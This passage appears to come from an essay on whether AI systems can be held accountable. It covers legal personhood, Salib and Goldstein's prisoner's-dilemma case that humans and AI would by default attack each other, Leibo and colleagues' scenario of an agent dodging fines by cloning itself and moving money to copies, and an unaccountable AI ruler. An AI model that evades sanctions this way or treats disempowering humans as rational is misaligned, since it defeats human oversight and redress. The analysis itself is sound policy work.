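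Companies can't suffer either, but we often hold them responsible. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that an organisation can be responsible for what it does, in addition to its members' own responsibility, if it is a moral agent. Roughly, this means it can make moral judgments about its options and act on them. When a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge and nearly two hundred people died, each individual's responsibility seemed too small for the scale of the deaths, and holding the company itself responsible could account for the rest. List has tentatively extended this reasoning to AI systems that act with enough autonomy.

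The comparison with companies is weak on one point, because a fine gives an AI system a reason to avoid another only if the system wants the money. A fine on a company takes money from its shareholders, who want to avoid another and can dismiss its managers. List doesn't rely on AI responsibility alone. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, he would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it moral or somebody had agreed to take on liability for it. The paper objects that requiring a "moral" AI system is too demanding, because building one is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

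### Something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) think the law could give AI systems something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that humans and advanced AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, even though both would be better off at peace. Some invented numbers show the problem, with the humans' result first:

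| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans and AI systems each get one more point by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack, and each ends up with 1 point.

Threatening to punish the AI systems wouldn't help. According to an article in Lawfare, they would already expect humans to switch them off, so a court could threaten them with nothing worse. A law against harming them needlessly would also have little effect. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving them the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. Humans and AI systems could then profit from trading with each other for years. If this raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, because attacking would still bring only 4.

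Peace would not be guaranteed, since a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack first. But AI systems with property could pay damages, and they would have a reason to avoid having to.

Copying makes this harder. Leibo and colleagues warn that an AI agent might escape a sanction by cloning itself and obtaining new credentials, as dishonest directors close one company and open another to avoid its debts. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by breaking a contract, and has a 40% chance of being caught and fined 50. Its expected fine is 20, so it keeps its word. If it can move its money to a copy nine times out of ten before the court acts, the expected fine falls to

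0.4 × 0.1 × 50 = 2,

and cheating pays. If the agent has to deposit the 50 with the court before it can trade at all, the expected loss goes back up to 20.

The risk of losing a deposit would deter even an agent that didn't care whether it survived, as long as it cared about something money could buy. If a thousand copies of an AI all wanted to build telescopes, a fine that left less money for telescopes would set back all of them. But a dismissed copy would lose very little if another copy with the same goals took its place.

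None of these measures would hold an AI ruler accountable. Deposits and fines depend on a court that can take an agent's money, and trade is attractive only to someone who can't take what they want by force. AI systems might be accountable in a society that people still govern, but in 2071 nobody could make an AI ruler pay a fine.

### The case against AI persons

A company or an AI system that can own property and face a lawsuit is a legal person, whether or not it is conscious. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) opposes this status for current AI systems because it would make accountability more confused. The law would have to specify which copy was the person if a company ran ten thousand copies of a model, and whose debts survived if engineers merged two models. The paper also raises a concern about fairness, since a company could create hundreds of AI persons that owned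 copyrighted works and produced them far faster than any human author.

AI persons could also shield the companies behind them from liability. Leibo and colleagues describe the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with. If the business failed, the owner owed no more than the fund. They suggest a digital version, in which an AI agent must have registered capital or insurance to cover damage it might do. But a shipping company could give its agent $10,000 and let it direct cargo worth $50 million. Anyone the agent harmed could sue it but might collect almost nothing. The capital would have to match the risk, or the company would have to stay liable as well.

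Leibo and colleagues think that some form of personhood will be necessary anyway, because an agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner died. They compare such an agent to a ship whose owner is far away or hidden behind other companies. If the ship causes damage, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. In their view, legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that we can assign separately, so an AI agent could have the duties of a ship without getting a vote.

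When a court seizes a ship, the owner often pays to get it back, but nobody may pay for an ownerless agent. A court could still seize the agent's money and stop it, but the law could achieve the same thing by requiring every agent to have a living human or an existing company responsible for it and shutting down any that didn't. Leibo and colleagues reply that some owners will die or hide. That is true, but their own scheme would let registrars withdraw an agent's right to operate, which doesn't require the agent to be a person.

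An AI system could perhaps become the "someone" in the argument, so the claim that it never could is too strong. For now it probably can't, because researchers often can't tell whether the reasons a system gives are its real ones, and it has nothing to lose under the law. If this changed, the woman might be satisfied with an AI planner that she could take to court. Humans would then need to be in the forum that judges the planner's answers, but they wouldn't necessarily have to give those answers.

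An accountable human may still offer something the planner doesn't, because a minister is affected by her own decisions. She might grow old in the mountain town, and her daughter might have a baby there in January.

### Finding out that you were wrong

Another argument for accountability is practical, because mistakes are easier to find when the people who made them have to explain themselves. From 1999, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters after software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office insisted that the software was reliable. When several hundred postmasters sued, it had to disclose records of faults and let lawyers question its witnesses, and in 2019 a judge ruled that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. Establishing this took twenty years, which is a poor record for the courts, but it might have taken longer without them.

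Mistakes about values are harder to find. In 1952 an English court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of "gross indecency" with another man, and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. The police and the judge could have justified their conduct to almost any official body in the country, because it would have shared their view. Years of public argument, followed by a vote in Parliament, changed the law in 1967. So accountability is best at exposing mistakes that the body holding people to account can recognise. When a whole society is mistaken, free discussion and collective control probably matter more.

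Such mistakes could be very costly if a society made them permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, distinguishes "surviving", which means avoiding catastrophes that destroy nearly all of the future's value, from "flourishing", which is how good the future is if we survive. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but that a surviving future would be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add

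0.2 × 10% = 2%

of the best feasible future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 90% = 72%,

or 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, though they are guesses, and he admits that flourishing may be much harder to improve.

Extinction is a failure to survive in this sense, and MacAskill gives permanent disempowerment as another example. Accountability belongs mostly under flourishing, if anywhere. MacAskill sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process, a question close to the one about the fourth condition. He also accepts that a future run by AI systems could be nearly the best possible, provided they found the right moral view and acted on it. The benevolent ruler's country might therefore score very highly on his scale, even though nobody in it can remove the ruler.

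### Could the machines correct themselves?

An AI ruler could look for its own mistakes, and it might be far better than any parliament at finding factual ones. It could have found the faults in Horizon in an afternoon. Forethought's essay on improving the future suggests why it might also correct moral mistakes. A system with slightly wrong moral beliefs will tend to preserve them, but one with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may use that method to improve itself. So we might want AI systems that are uncertain about ethics and try to find out what is right. According to the essay, companies are unlikely to build them, because customers prefer predictable models and controversial moral views are bad for business.

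A ruler that checks its decisions against its own standards can't easily discover that the standards are wrong. Suppose it catches 99% of its factual errors every year but has no chance of noticing one basic moral error. Human critics are much worse at finding mistakes, and in any decade they have only a 5% chance of noticing this one and getting it corrected. After two hundred years, the chance that they have succeeded is

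1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

while the ruler's is still zero. The critics could be AI systems too, if they reasoned differently enough from the ruler and it had to listen to them. And human critics will sometimes "correct" things that were right. Forethought's essay guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much.

Another proposal is to give the ruler a self-correcting goal. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky described humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. A superintelligence that pursued this goal would keep improving its idea of what people wanted rather than treat this century's opinions as final.

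Nobody knows how to build such a system or how to check that it had understood us. The idea may also be self-defeating. People have always tried to gain more control over their surroundings. If they would still want this after learning everything relevant, a ruler that respected their wishes would have to give control of the country back to them. This isn't certain, since people happily leave some things to others. Patients don't want to control their surgeon's hands, for example, though most do want to be able to change surgeons.

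If machines could one day find all our mistakes, including moral ones, the practical argument would give us no reason to keep humans accountable. The argument is much stronger now, because nobody can tell whether a machine has this ability. If a society gave up its other ways of finding mistakes before machines could find them all, it might never learn that it had acted too soon.

### A condition or a means?

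To find out whether an argument makes accountability a condition of a good future or only a means to one, we can imagine that something else does the same job equally well. Suppose a country has a machine that finds every error, pays every victim and keeps every official honest, but nobody ever has to answer a question. Some of the arguments would have nothing left to complain about:

| Argument | Does it still object? | What it makes accountability |
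|---|---|---|
| It exposes errors | No | A means |
| It deters carelessness and compensates victims | No | A means |
| Voters need it to judge their government | Probably not, if they can learn the facts in another way | A means to democracy |
| Nobody should have power over others without explaining how they use it (from Scanlon) | Yes, unless explaining would cost too much | A condition that can give way |
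| People are entitled to demand an answer from whoever wronged them (from Darwall) | Yes | A condition |
| People need a way to contest decisions about them (from Pettit) | Yes | A condition |

The last three arguments support the fourth condition in its own right, but none of them requires the accountable party to be human. Darwall's comes closest, because he thinks we can address such demands only to someone who can recognise them and hold themselves to them. We may not know for a long time whether an AI system can do that.

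They also don't show that a future is good only if somebody answers for every decision. No society has ever met that standard, so it would imply that there has never been a good one. In every country people now consider decent, someone has asked a hospital why a relative died and received a form letter. The defensible version of the fourth condition is that people who suffer serious harm can normally find someone who has to answer them, and that those who can't are exceptions whom the society is trying to help. The woman's country fails even this, because its courts won't hear her case and nobody is trying to change that.
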